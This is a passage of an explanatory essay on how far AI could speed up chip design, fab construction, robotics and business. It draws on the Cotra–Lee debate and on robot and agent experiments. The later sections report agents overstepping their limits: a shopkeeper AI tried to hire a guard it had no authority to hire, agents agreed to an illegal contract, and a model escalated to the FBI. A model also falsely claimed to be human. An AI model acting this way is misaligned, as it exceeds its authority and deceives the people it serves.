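The companies that sell chip design software claim much larger speed-ups. Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* collects their figures, all from the vendors or their customers. Cadence says one loop of testing code fell from five weeks to less than a day, a speed-up of more than 40 times. Synopsys claims a speed-up of two times, or up to five in select cases, for the whole path from specification to tested code. The companies measured different things, but Amdahl's law predicts this kind of gap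 between one step and the whole job.

Gains in layout are harder to find. A layout program can take days or weeks to finish a run, so an agent that decides instantly what to try next still has to wait for the result. A good layout also has to balance speed, power and area, so there is no simple pass-or-fail test.

### AlphaChip and AlphaEvolve

AI's role in layout was controversial long before these agents. In 2021, Google researchers led by Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie published a paper in *Nature* about the system now called AlphaChip. The system treats layout as a game in which the AI places one large block at a time and then gets a score based on estimates such as total wire length. The researchers reported that it produced layouts in under six hours that matched or beat those of human experts.

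Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method and reported in 2023 that an older search technique, simulated annealing, usually did better. Google's researchers replied that the San Diego team hadn't first trained the rebuilt version on earlier chips, had used much less computing power and had stopped training too soon. Igor Markov, a chip design researcher at Synopsys, argued in 2024 that outsiders couldn't reproduce the original results. *Nature* investigated and let the paper stand, with an addendum.

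Google DeepMind says Google used AlphaChip for three generations of its AI chips. That is good evidence that Google finds AlphaChip useful, but it doesn't settle whether AlphaChip beats the best alternatives, because outsiders can't run other tools on Google's secret designs.

AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, made a smaller and clearer improvement in 2025. It uses language models to propose changes to a program and keeps the changes that score well on automatic tests. It found unnecessary bits to remove from an arithmetic circuit that engineers had already optimised, and Google planned to use the new version in a future chip. DeepMind's white paper, which had not been peer reviewed, adds that software used later in the design process found the same saving independently.

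### Developing a manufacturing process

A fab builds a chip in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, it coats the wafer with material, prints a pattern on it with light and etches away the unneeded material. A new process requires recipes for hundreds of such steps.

Engineers can do some parts of chip fabrication by computation, such as designing masks. Light blurs as it passes through a mask, so they use computers to calculate a distorted mask pattern that will print the right shape. Nvidia claimed in 2023 that its software could do this overnight for a mask that used to take two weeks. Most of that gain came from moving the calculation to graphics processors, and Nvidia later said that AI made it about twice as fast again. The faster calculation saves days or weeks in a project that takes years.

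Engineers have to process real wafers for much of the remaining work. The Semiconductor Industry Association said in 2021 that a wafer takes about 12 weeks on average to go through a fab, or 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. Engineers can get some answers sooner by testing a few steps at a time. TSMC began research on its 2-nanometre process in 2019 and started volume production in late 2025.

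AI might help engineers find the right settings for manufacturing equipment. In 2023, Keren Kanarik and colleagues at Lam Research, which makes etching machines, published a study in *Nature* in which engineers and algorithms competed to find settings for etching a deep, narrow hole. Each trial cost the players money. Algorithms working alone rarely beat the best engineer. Engineers were better at getting roughly the right result and algorithms were better at the final adjustments, so having an engineer start and an algorithm finish halved the cost.

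Those algorithms were simple and had no built-in information about the physics of etching, so a current AI model might also do well at the start. But the contest took place in a simulator, and a new process may depend on effects that no simulator includes yet.

### Building the fab and installing the machines

*No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) covers about 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. They took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to the start of production. The average was 584 days in Japan and 736 in the Americas. In the United States, it rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, while in Taiwan it rose only from 610 to 642.

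These figures leave out the time before construction. American permits for a large project can take 12 to 18 months, according to *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction* by CSIS, a Washington research centre. The construction firm Exyte estimates that a fab takes about 38 months in the United States and 19 in Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*. Exyte attributes the difference to American permits and to crews there not working around the clock.

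AI can help plan a building site or fill in a permit application, but workers still have to pour the foundations, fit the pipes and install the equipment. One of ASML's most advanced printing machines arrives in 40 freight containers, on 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Better planning could make a real difference, since Taiwanese builders finish a fab in 19 months rather than three years. Getting well below 19 months would probably take new building methods or robots.

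### Raising the yield

The first wafers from a new process usually contain many faulty chips. Engineers look for the cause, change something and run more wafers. When they copy a process from another fab, they can reach good yields within months. A new process often keeps improving for a year or more after production starts.

AI already helps engineers search for the causes of chip failures. Inspection machines scan the wafers for defects, and software sorts what they find. In a peer-reviewed paper from 2015, Ming-Ju Wu and colleagues used more than 800,000 maps of real wafers to train a program to recognise patterns of failed chips, such as rings and scratches. A ring of failures near the edge may suggest which kind of step went wrong, but several machines could have caused it, so engineers then have to test the machines themselves. Chipmakers publish little about how they run their fabs,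 so outsiders know much less about AI's role in fabrication than in chip design.

Yield also cannot exceed 100%, so a fab with an 80% yield could get at most 25% more working chips from the same number of wafers. For a larger increase, the company would have to process more wafers or change the chip.

### If thinking took no time

Amdahl's law gives a rough limit on how much time AI could save by doing every mental step instantly. For a chip, the time from tape-out to first use would remain. SemiAnalysis puts Jalapeño's tape-out around late 2025, and OpenAI plans to start using the chip by the end of 2026, which makes this period about 13 months. The table uses the same 13 months for a more complex chip.

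In the table, all of a fab's permit time counts as mental work, which is a generous assumption. Nobody outside TSMC knows how much of the six years it takes to develop a new process is spent thinking. The last row is based on an illustrative assumption that 12 wafer runs had to be done one after another, at 14 weeks each.

| Project | Time now | Time left if thinking is instant | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
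| AI chip with nine months of design | 22 months | 13 months | 1.7 times |
| Complex chip with 18–36 months of design | 31–49 months | 13 months | 2.4–3.8 times |
| New American fab | 38 months | 20–26 months | 1.5–1.9 times |
| New manufacturing process | 72 months | 39 months | 1.9 times |

Even with perfect design skill, each round of the chip technology loop would take about a year if only the design changed, and probably several years if it needed a new manufacturing process.

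Some of the remaining time could also shrink. While OpenAI waits to use Jalapeño, it is still testing the chip for production and improving its software, and AI can do part of that work. But the design stage includes long runs of layout software, which would still take time even if the thinking were instant.

The largest uncertainty is how many physical trials AI would need, which matters more here than how fast it thinks. Amdahl's law treats that number as fixed, but a better engineer learns more from each wafer. If AI needed four runs in sequence instead of 12, the new process would take 13 months, about 5.6 times faster.

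### If every chip worker vanished

In his debate with Cotra, Timothy B. Lee imagined that everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappears, but the machines and textbooks remain. Lee thinks the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the fabs because of tacit knowledge, the know-how that practitioners use but have not written down. Thousands of people in Taiwan each know very specific things, such as the settings one machine needs to avoid a certain problem.

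The newcomers would have a little more than textbooks to work with, because fab machines store their recipes and the fab's computers hold years of sensor readings and maintenance records. But a recipe doesn't include the engineer's reasons for choosing it, or instructions for what to change when a part wears down.

Cotra replied that companies would already have trained AI on this know-how, because automating the Taiwanese worker's job is profitable. She also said that AI may become so good at learning that it could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and then work it out by trial and error.

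Lee doubted that automating fabs further would be very profitable. He thought fabs had probably automated most of their routine tasks already, and he asked whether replacing the remaining people would make a fab run much faster. If it only saved their salaries, the gain would be modest. Cotra answered that the real gain would come from building more fabs, since TSMC isn't expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects for AI chips. Lee agreed that more fabs would be profitable, but suggested that the main obstacle might be moving tacit knowledge to new places.

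That strengthens the incentive, because a company that could copy its experts' knowledge would no longer have to move the experts. Nvidia already does something similar in chip design by training models on its own code, documents and engineering records. But only the chipmakers have the records and the fabs, so an AI company couldn't train such models without their cooperation. The records may also leave out the most important knowledge. For example, if an engineer recognises a failing pump by its sound, somebody has to record the sound and her response.

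Learning by trial works, since engineers do it for every new process, but they need years even with experience of the previous one. If a beginner needed 50 full wafer runs in sequence, at 14 weeks each, restarting a fab would take more than 13 years, while five runs would take 16 months. Lee's estimate of decades and Cotra's optimism could therefore both be reasonable, depending on how much the learner learns from each run. For now, the board game results support Lee's estimate, because mid-2026 models hardly improved with practice.

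### What TSMC moved to Arizona

TSMC's plant in Arizona is an example of moving this knowledge. The company announced the project in 2020 and planned to start full production in 2024. It later delayed that start to 2025, and delayed the start of a second fab from 2026 to 2027 or 2028. Fortune (2024) reported that TSMC couldn't find enough skilled staff to install the equipment, and that workers had struggled with safety and management problems. McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs* adds that few American builders had the experience to deliver such a project.

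In July 2023, TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said he might have to fly in engineers from Taiwan to help build the plant (Gordon 2023, *TSMC complains it can't find enough skilled workers*). A year later, the New York Times reported that about half of the plant's roughly 2,200 employees had come from Taiwan.

Once the machines were working, progress was quick. The fab began making trial wafers in April 2024. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Arizona achieves production yields similar to those at its fabs* cited a Bloomberg report that the fab's yields had caught up with those of a TSMC plant in Tainan, Taiwan. In October, the head of TSMC's American division said on a webinar that the yield was about 4 percentage points higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan, according to a participant cited in a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune.

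These are TSMC's own figures for early production, and the company doesn't publish its yields. They also concern a process that TSMC was already running in Taiwan. Still, building and equipping the plant took far longer than getting the process to work there. About four years passed between the announcement and the first trial wafers, and about six months between those wafers and the reported yield.

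The Arizona plant gives some support to Cotra's argument about training, since it suggests that experts can move a complicated process to a new place and run it there with many new colleagues. An AI system that learned as well as a new engineer could presumably pick up much of the same knowledge by working beside those experts. But because the experts came along, the plant doesn't test Lee's scenario or show whether anyone could learn the process without experts to ask.

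The delays also show that installing a fab's machines takes tacit knowledge, as running the fab does. TSMC knew how to make the chips but was short of people who could install the machines. An AI system with all the knowledge of TSMC's process engineers would have had the same shortage unless it could also train installers or replace them.

Companies can sometimes copy a process without fully understanding it. Under Intel's "Copy Exactly" method, engineers setting up a new fab duplicate everything in the original that might affect the chips, down to details of the pipework, because they can't always tell which details matter. An AI system could use this approach too, as long as it had a working fab to copy.

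The Japanese company Rapidus is a partial test of whether newcomers can learn to mass-produce advanced chips without a partner that already does. Rapidus was founded in 2022, has never mass-produced chips, and aims to start making 2-nanometre chips in volume in 2027. It gets its technology from IBM and sent engineers to train at IBM's research site in New York state, but IBM doesn't mass-produce advanced chips either. Many of Rapidus's engineers, however, are industry veterans. If they quickly reached yields close to TSMC's, the tacit knowledge of mass production would look easier to rediscover than Lee expects.

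## Robotics: are bodies or brains the limit?

TSMC's shortage of people to install machines in Arizona would have mattered much less if robots could do the job. Companies already make thousands of humanoid robots a year, but most can't do much useful work yet. If the main problem is the software that controls them, automated AI researchers might solve it quickly, and existing robots could download the new software. Better software would help far less if the main problem is clumsy hands, missing sensors, short battery life or the cost of repairs.

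### Two forecasts for self-sufficient AI

Cotra and Lee argued about this in Asterisk because their forecasts for self-sufficient AI depend on it. Self-sufficient AI means AI systems and machines that could maintain themselves and keep multiplying if every human died. In an early 2026 blog post, Cotra wrote that robots would have to, among other things, keep the power grid running, mine very pure quartz, turn it into chips and build data centres for them. This goes further than her adequacy threshold for AI production, because the machines have to expand as well as produce something.

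Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20%.

The disagreement is much more about robots' bodies than about how clever AI will become. According to Cotra, Lee wrote on Twitter that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years. He expects bodies to cause the delay. The human hand has many touch sensors and can grip an object firmly without crushing it. A human body can also work for decades and heals when cut. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days.

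Lee draws on his reporting about Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots deliver lunches along pavements. He watched them at a university six years before the debate and concluded that they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. He doesn't think they needed a major hardware breakthrough, and he suspects that maintenance and thin profit margins slowed them down. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get 100 million or a billion affordable humanoids into use after somebody builds one with all the physical abilities of a person.

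Cotra thinks control is the bigger obstacle, as she believes it was for self-driving cars. She expects companies to train robots on a very broad range of physical tasks, as they trained language models on similarly broad text, so that many manual skills arrive at around the same time. She also thinks very capable AI could avoid the need for humanoids by directing laboratory research and developing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thinks smart enough AI would probably find something like this, but that it could take decades.

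He also doubts that humanoids make sense for most jobs. A robot bolted to the factory floor is cheaper and easier to repair, and a person can bring it the parts. Companies might therefore automate 95–99% of a job and hire people for the rest. Those people would have to be spread around the world, since a mine in Chile, for example, needs someone on site. Cotra guesses that today's AI depends on the work of tens of millions of people, and she would like researchers to track how fast that number falls.

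### Whether robots need a sense of touch

We can partly test whether a robot's body or its brain is the limit by having a person control it remotely. If the person can do the job, the body is good enough for it and the robot lacks only control. Patel's observation that people can do useful work this way with little training therefore supports Cotra's view. But an hour of remote control can't show whether the robot's elbow would last a year, and Lee considers durability just as important.

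Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes Roomba vacuums, has argued that robots lack something more basic, which is data about touch. According to a summary of his argument by Clara Collier, who moderated the debate between Cotra and Lee, human dexterity relies on a very sophisticated sense of touch, and engineers don't yet have sensors that could record the signals a robot would need to learn from. If Brooks is right, the body limits the brain, because even an excellent learner can't learn from data that nobody has recorded.

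Collier also gave the usual reply, that robots can make up for a missing sense with a different one. Self-driving cars use radar and laser scanners to measure things their cameras can't.

Some recent results count against Brooks. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of difficult chores says he had assumed that turning a key in a lock and spreading peanut butter would require force sensors. The start-up Physical Intelligence got robots to do both using only cameras. It trained a model on recordings of people performing each task hundreds of times by remote control.

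However, the company's success rate on the challenge averaged only about 52%, and its robot took about five times as long as a person to use the key. Robots can evidently do such jobs sometimes with cameras alone, but they may still need a sense of touch to do them quickly and almost every time.

Brooks has also warned that a humanoid robot can hurt people if it falls over. A robot twice as tall as another, with the same proportions and materials, hits the ground with 16 times the energy because it weighs eight times as much and has twice as far to fall. Better control could make falls rarer, and a robot on a heavy wheeled base would avoid most of the problem.

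### What robots could do in early 2026

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), written for Epoch AI, reviews 14 tasks that robots might do without human control. The assessments are based on the best robot available for each task, whatever its shape. The table lists the tasks by how close they are to ordinary commercial use. Speeds without a unit are relative to human speed.

| Task | Stage | Reliability | Speed | New places or objects |
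|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and move varied warehouse items | In production | Over 99% | About the same or faster | Many kinds of item in a fixed setting |
| Inspect things underwater | In production | Probably well over 99% | 1.5 knots | Works in open water |
| Deliver food | Pilot | High, but wheeled robots sometimes get stuck | About 7 km/h on wheels | Small zones in a few cities |
| Carry a person through a building | Pilot | Not measured | About 3–4 km/h | Largely untested |
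| Sort packages on a conveyor belt | Works in the lab | 95% | 4 times slower | None shown |
| Fold basic laundry | Works in the lab | 95% on T-shirts, 75% on jeans | 5–20 times slower | New homes and garments |
| Tidy a bedroom | Works in the lab | Often fails at first | Slow | New homes and objects |
| Insert keys and other small objects | Limited, in the lab | Often low or unclear | 3–5 times slower | None shown |
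| Connect cables inside a computer | Limited, in the lab | 99–100% on easier connectors | 27 seconds per connector in one test | Easily reached sockets only |
| Clean a kitchen | Limited, in the lab | Parts of the job only | 40% slower to over 4 times slower | Some wiping and tidying in new homes |
| Water plants | Limited, in the lab | Spills water | Up to twice as slow | None shown |
| Take out the rubbish | Limited, in the lab | Parts of the job only | About 10 times slower | A few workplaces, with remote human help |
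| Cook simple meals | Early research | Unclear | 1.7–2.5 times slower | No new recipes learned |
| Assemble flat-pack furniture | Early research | A person drives the screws | Not reported | None shown |

Low speed is less of a limit than it seems, because robots can work longer hours than people. A robot that works 20 hours a day works 140 hours a week, so it could take three and a half times as long on each task as someone on a 40-hour week and still get as much done.

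Price doesn't rule out many uses either. The cheapest humanoid in the review costs $13,500, a more capable one costs $130,000, and a machine that unloads lorries costs an estimated $300,000 to $500,000. Rivière and Denain calculate that a $20,000 robot would pay for itself in about two years if it replaced a weekly cleaner at $175 a visit.

Reliability is a bigger problem, especially for long jobs. A robot that gets each step of a ten-step chore right 95% of the time finishes the chore without a mistake only about 60% of the time. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) cites a figure from Stanford's AI Index that robots fail about 88% of household tasks.

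Rivière and Denain identify transfer as the main bottleneck. Companies usually train a robot on one task in one place, and seldom show it coping with a different lock or kitchen. This supports Cotra, since adapting to a new lock depends mostly on perception and learning. But the robots' bodies also caused some of the failures. One robot could carry a rubbish bag out of a building but couldn't tie it, because it had only one arm. The best four-legged robots run for about two hours on a charge.

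Robots already in commercial use fit Lee's view better. Amazon's Vulcan, which packs items into warehouse shelves, is an arm that works in an area without people and calls for a human when it can't handle something. The lorry unloader needs an employee to bring it to the right place. In both cases, the company arranged the work to suit a specialised machine and kept people for the rest.

### Robot models that recombine skills

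Most of the recent progress in handling objects has come from robot foundation models. Developers train these models on broad data, which can include text, images, video and robot movements, then adapt them to particular jobs. In one comparison that Rivière and Denain cite, the Toyota Research Institute ran 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation. A broadly trained model, once adapted, matched or beat single-task models on nearly all of the tasks.

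Two months after Epoch's review, Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reported what the company calls the first signs of recombining skills. One model matched versions the company had tuned for individual tasks. It could also operate kitchen appliances that were new to it and folded laundry on a type of robot for which the company had no laundry data.

Tokenfeed, a news site, reports an 80% success rate for folding T-shirts on that robot and says people did about as well on their first attempts at controlling it. This is a second-hand account of a company's own result. If it is accurate, the model had caught up with people using the same arms, at least on that chore, and better hands might now help more than better control.

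Google DeepMind is less optimistic about moving skills between robots. When the company released new robot models in July 2026, Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (2026) said that transferring skills from one robot body to another "remains incredibly difficult". The company says the models can control a humanoid's whole body, and SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) says they can reportedly do chores with hundreds of steps. Outsiders can't easily check these claims, because only selected testers can use On-Device 2, one of the models that control movement (Google DeepMind, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2*, 2026).

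Progress in language models reaches robots through these systems. Google DeepMind built the model that plans the robot's work on Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, according to the model card for *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026). Physical Intelligence also built π0.7 on one of Google's open language models and added a smaller network that produces the movements, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. So a better language model gives robot developers a better starting point, but they still have to train it to control a robot's movements.

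Automated researchers would improve a robot model more slowly than a coding model. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* points out that testing a robot model takes either large simulations or real robots, and that somebody has to reset the scene after each attempt. If the robot folds a shirt, for example, somebody has to crumple it again.

Developers are looking for cheaper ways to train robots. Physical Intelligence reports that as it scales up its models, they become able to learn from videos of people, and that reinforcement learning on real tasks makes its robots faster and more reliable. If videos of people could replace most of the remote-control sessions, a company would need far fewer robots to collect data.

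### Programming a robot dog

Robot models show what training on physical data can achieve. Other experiments test how much a language model not trained for robotics can do with a robot.

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) gave eight of the company's researchers and engineers a day to make four-legged robots fetch beach balls. None of them had much experience with robots. The organisers randomly assigned four to work with Claude and four to work without it. The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, while the other team completed six. On the tasks that both teams completed, the team with Claude took about half as long.

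Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the robot and reading its sensors. The team without Claude believed incorrect advice it found online and rejected the easiest way to connect until the organisers gave it a hint. Claude was less useful elsewhere. That team was quicker to write a program for steering the robot, though its program was harder to use. Neither team got its robot to fetch the ball by itself.

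At the time, the newest Claude model couldn't get past connecting to the robot without human help. Less than a year later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, reported on a second phase in which Claude Opus 4.7 worked alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first instruction and approved each step. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, the times were:

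| Who did the work | Total time |
|---|---|
| People without Claude | 361 minutes |
| People with Claude | 181 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone (average of three trials) | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

Anthropic says it had made no concerted effort to improve its models at robotics, so this looks like unplanned transfer, though between closely related skills. These tasks were mostly programming, such as reading data from a camera or detecting a ball in a picture, and Anthropic trains Claude heavily for programming.

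Opus 4.7 still failed to fetch the ball. It got the robot behind the ball but couldn't control its pushes well enough. In this case, at least, the brain was the limit, because the body could do the job. People had nudged the ball home using a hand controller, and a researcher with more robotics experience had written a program that fetched it automatically.

### Language models in control of robots

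Anthropic tested control more directly in July 2026. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) connected 12 language models from several companies to robots, mostly in simulation. A model could control the robot's movements directly, write a program to control it, train a controller by reinforcement learning, or give instructions to a controller that already worked.

The models did badly when they moved the robot themselves. Using a robot arm in a simulated kitchen, the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed 5.5% of tasks such as putting a plate on the stove, and several models completed none. They failed partly because they had trouble judging where objects were. Mythos's success rate on a subset of the tasks rose from 6% to 32% when it could place a pointer on an object to read the distance.

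Language models are also too slow to balance a legged robot command by command. Balancing takes about 83 commands a second, but current models produce one every few seconds, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. The researchers paused the simulation while the models decided what to do, so the results show what the models could do if speed were not a problem.

A slow model can still control a robot by writing or training a fast controller. This task is also the closest test of what an automated robotics researcher would do. Given four hours and a graphics processor, GPT-5.4 and Mythos trained the best controllers for the legged robots. Some models also wrote programs directly that could balance the four-legged robot for nearly two seconds, about as long as the test lasted. But no model ever got the humanoid to stand up from the floor, whether it wrote the controller or trained it.

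Another experiment paired the language models with MolmoAct, a robot model that could already do 40 of the kitchen tasks. Every language model made it worse at those tasks, often by overriding its correct decisions. The researchers then added three tasks that MolmoAct could never complete alone, and Mythos completed a significant share of them by supervising it. The general model's judgement therefore helped only on unfamiliar tasks, where robots most need it.

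No model completed a lap of an office corridor with a real robot dog. The models missed turnings or lost track of which way the robot was facing. One Claude model detected a small bin ahead but misjudged it as safely off to the left, and the robot walked into the bin and dragged it for a couple of metres.

Practice helped on easy courses but not on hard ones. In one simulated test, the models had to plan a whole route from a map before moving. Mythos did well on a simple L-shaped corridor after a single example, but neither it nor Opus 4.7 succeeded on a longer course, even after 20 practice runs. Princeton's *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction* (March 2026) found a similar limit in agents based on several leading models, which failed its harder block-building tasks. The researchers suspect the agents don't explore enough.

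### Planning how to make a part

Skilled manual work also involves planning. In *Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks*, Karvonen (2025) asked leading models how to cut a simple brass part on two common workshop machines. Karvonen, an AI researcher who used to machine prototype rocket parts, says most machinists would find this job routine.

Most models couldn't describe the part correctly from its picture. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes could, but its plans still contained mistakes that a beginner should notice. They called for clamping one end of the part and then drilling a hole in that end, where the clamp would be in the way. They also didn't account for how a long, thin piece of brass bends and vibrates under the cutting tool.

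A machinist might solve the bending problem by starting with a much thicker bar and cutting it to the final width in one deep pass, so the surrounding metal supports the part. Textbooks usually recommend several light cuts. Karvonen says machinists learn the trick from mentors, and he thinks the models failed mainly because their training data contained too little of this tacit knowledge.

By 2026, the models had improved somewhat. *Frontier models can (sometimes) plan how to machine simple parts*, by Andy, a mechanical engineer who co-founded Amodo, describes an automatically scored test in which models planned how to make two parts. Some attempts produced a fully correct plan for the simpler part, but none did for the harder one. On the harder part, the models, especially Claude Opus 4.6, tended to get lost in long reasoning and give no answer that could be scored. Asking the models to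 check their work didn't improve their scores.

Each plan had to pass about 30 to 50 checks, and a single failure usually meant a ruined part. If a model had an independent 98% chance of getting each of 40 checks right, it would produce a perfect plan only 45% of the time. Small gains in accuracy on each check could therefore make a model that often fails succeed much more often. The test also came before Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which did much better than older models at measuring heat flow with a faulty simulator.

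The missing knowledge may not be hard to supply. *FORGE* reports that a lack of specialist knowledge limited the models more than poor vision did on its factory inspection tasks, and that further training on labelled examples made them considerably more accurate. Andy suspects that machine shops have old hard drives full of drawings paired with the instructions that made each part, which would be excellent training data.

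Karvonen notes that software can already simulate most of the cutting in this kind of machining, so an AI system could practise in simulation. Many other trades have no good simulator, and some mistakes take years to appear. If a builder applies waterproofing badly, for example, the wood may not rot until long after the job is finished. He accepts that an automated AI researcher might get round this by inventing a method that learns from much less data.

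### How fast factories could make robots

If better software suddenly made robots useful for most manual work, companies would still have to build enough of them. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates how long that might take with people running the factories. The last column assumes that demand surges at the end of 2027.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Plausible yearly rate by the end of 2030 |
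|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 16,000 | 6 months | 5–10 million |
| Four-legged | 81,000 | 10 months | 8–15 million |
| Robot arm | 570,000 | 8 years | Not estimated |
| Wheeled, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years | 150–600 million |
| Drone | 16 million | 2.7 years | 100–500 million |

Past surges in demand suggest how much production could speed up. American output of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. In the most comparable cases, the surge multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. Output of four-legged robots now grows about 2.3-fold a year, so a similar surge would raise that to between 3.2-fold and 5.1-fold.

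The first delay is building new factories. A company in a hurry could build one in six to nine months in China, but it would take two years or more in most Western countries. Western firms could save time by converting car plants, which takes six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about as much factory space as 20 of Tesla's Texas plants, 40,000 people to build it, and 40,000 to 120,000 to run it.

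Most components are plentiful. The scarcest are high-precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into a slow, strong movement at a joint. The world makes about 3 million of one important type each year, and Epoch's basic humanoid needs six of them. If robot makers bought all of them, they could build at most 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times as many as in 2025. Denain and Rivière think reducer production could grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand surged, because reducers are much easier to make than chips.

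Better hands would make the shortage worse. Tesla's current humanoid has about 50 motorised parts in each hand, and if other companies copied that design, each robot might need three times as many reducers. The present limit would then fall from 500,000 humanoids a year to fewer than 170,000. Companies may therefore have to choose between many clumsy robots and fewer dexterous ones. Lee thinks cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most jobs if people redesigned other machines to suit them, for example by fitting bigger knobs.

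These estimates allow a faster increase than Lee expects. If factories made 10 million humanoids in 2030 and doubled their output every year, the total would pass 100 million in 2033 and a billion in 2036. Those dates are about six and nine years after the surge began, compared with Lee's 10 to 20 years. Robots that helped build other robots could shorten this further, but Epoch's figures leave that out.

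But the number of robots at work also depends on how long they last:

robots at work = robots made per year × average working life in years

If factories built 10 million robots a year and each lasted five years, the workforce would level off at 50 million. If each wore out beyond repair after a week, only about 190,000 would be working at any time. Durability could therefore matter far more than production speed, and Epoch's review of robot abilities contains little long-term evidence on how durable humanoids are. AI systems might design longer-lasting joints, but engineers would still have to test them, either by running them for a long time or by wearing them out faster in the laboratory.

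Lee says a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots would be a sign that he is wrong, even if the robots weren't very good. Production of humanoids is already doubling every six months, but Denain and Rivière think most buyers want them for research or publicity. It would be more useful to count only the robots doing work that people would otherwise be paid to do, and to record how often those robots break down.

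## Running companies and winning political contests

Better robotic hands would transform robotics, but they matter less for running a company or a political campaign, which can hire people to do manual work. An AI system in charge of either would mostly have to read, write, talk and make decisions. Current models can do all of these, but it is unclear whether an AI system could do them well enough to beat human competitors.

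### Why these skills are slow to practise

The owner of a new shop may not find out for a year or two whether she chose the right street. Her competitors also react. If a discount brings in customers, the shop next door can match it, and then what she learned last month no longer holds. Reed argued that a simulation could only produce guesses about the reactions people reveal when they buy or vote. The shop owner also needs suppliers who trust her to pay them, and the legal power to sign a lease.

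With so few attempts, it is hard to tell whether training works. Suppose an AI company hopes a new training method will raise the share of AI-run businesses still trading after two years from 50% to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, by the usual statistical standard, it would need about 385 businesses using the new method and 385 using the old one. A company can collect 770 attempts at a short coding task in an afternoon, but American Senate elections fill only about 34 seats every two years, so a comparison of the same size would need every race for about 45 years.

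Earlier signals, such as weekly sales or opinion polls, can help. The United States also has more than 500,000 elected posts, most of them local, which provide many small contests to practise on. But both can mislead. A shop can raise its weekly sales by selling below cost, and a campaign strategy that wins a town council seat may not win a presidential election.

### An AI shopkeeper in an office

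In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI in real businesses, let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco lunchroom. Its instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, were to make a profit by buying popular products from wholesalers. People stocked the shelves. One of the model's main faults was selling products below cost.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports on both phases of the experiment. In the first, the model lost money. Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a large loss, and at one point it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave them better tools, including a record of what each item had cost. The business then had few losing weeks and expanded to New York and London.

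One of the most useful changes was a procedure that required the shopkeeper to research a new product's price and delivery time before quoting them to a customer. Anthropic also added a second AI agent as the shopkeeper's boss, which helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the boss approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. A company staffed by copies of one AI might have this problem on a larger scale.

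The agents also nearly broke the law. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents agreed before another employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, the shopkeeper tried to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage. It also had no authority to hire anyone.

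Anthropic suspects that many of the mistakes came from training the models to be helpful, which made them act like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, a habit that suits an assistant carried over to running a shop and did harm there, because customers took advantage of it. Wall Street Journal reporters later tested the system and talked it into giving away all its stock.

According to *Andon Labs lance Pion*, a French news article, leading models could run the office machine at a profit by late 2025. That is real progress within a year, on a business Anthropic had not specifically trained its models to run. But the models never had to find customers, because customers walked past the machine every day.

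### From a simulated year to a real street

Andon Labs also tests models in Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an AI runs a vending machine business for a year. When the benchmark came out, every model failed. One of the best models reported a financial cybercrime to the FBI and declared that its business was metaphysically impossible. According to *Andon Labs lance Pion*, a Claude model passed the human baseline in May 2025, and scores have kept rising with each new version.

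The second edition of Vending-Bench is harder because suppliers may be dishonest, deliveries fail and customers demand refunds. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, and reports that even the top models make only a small fraction of that.

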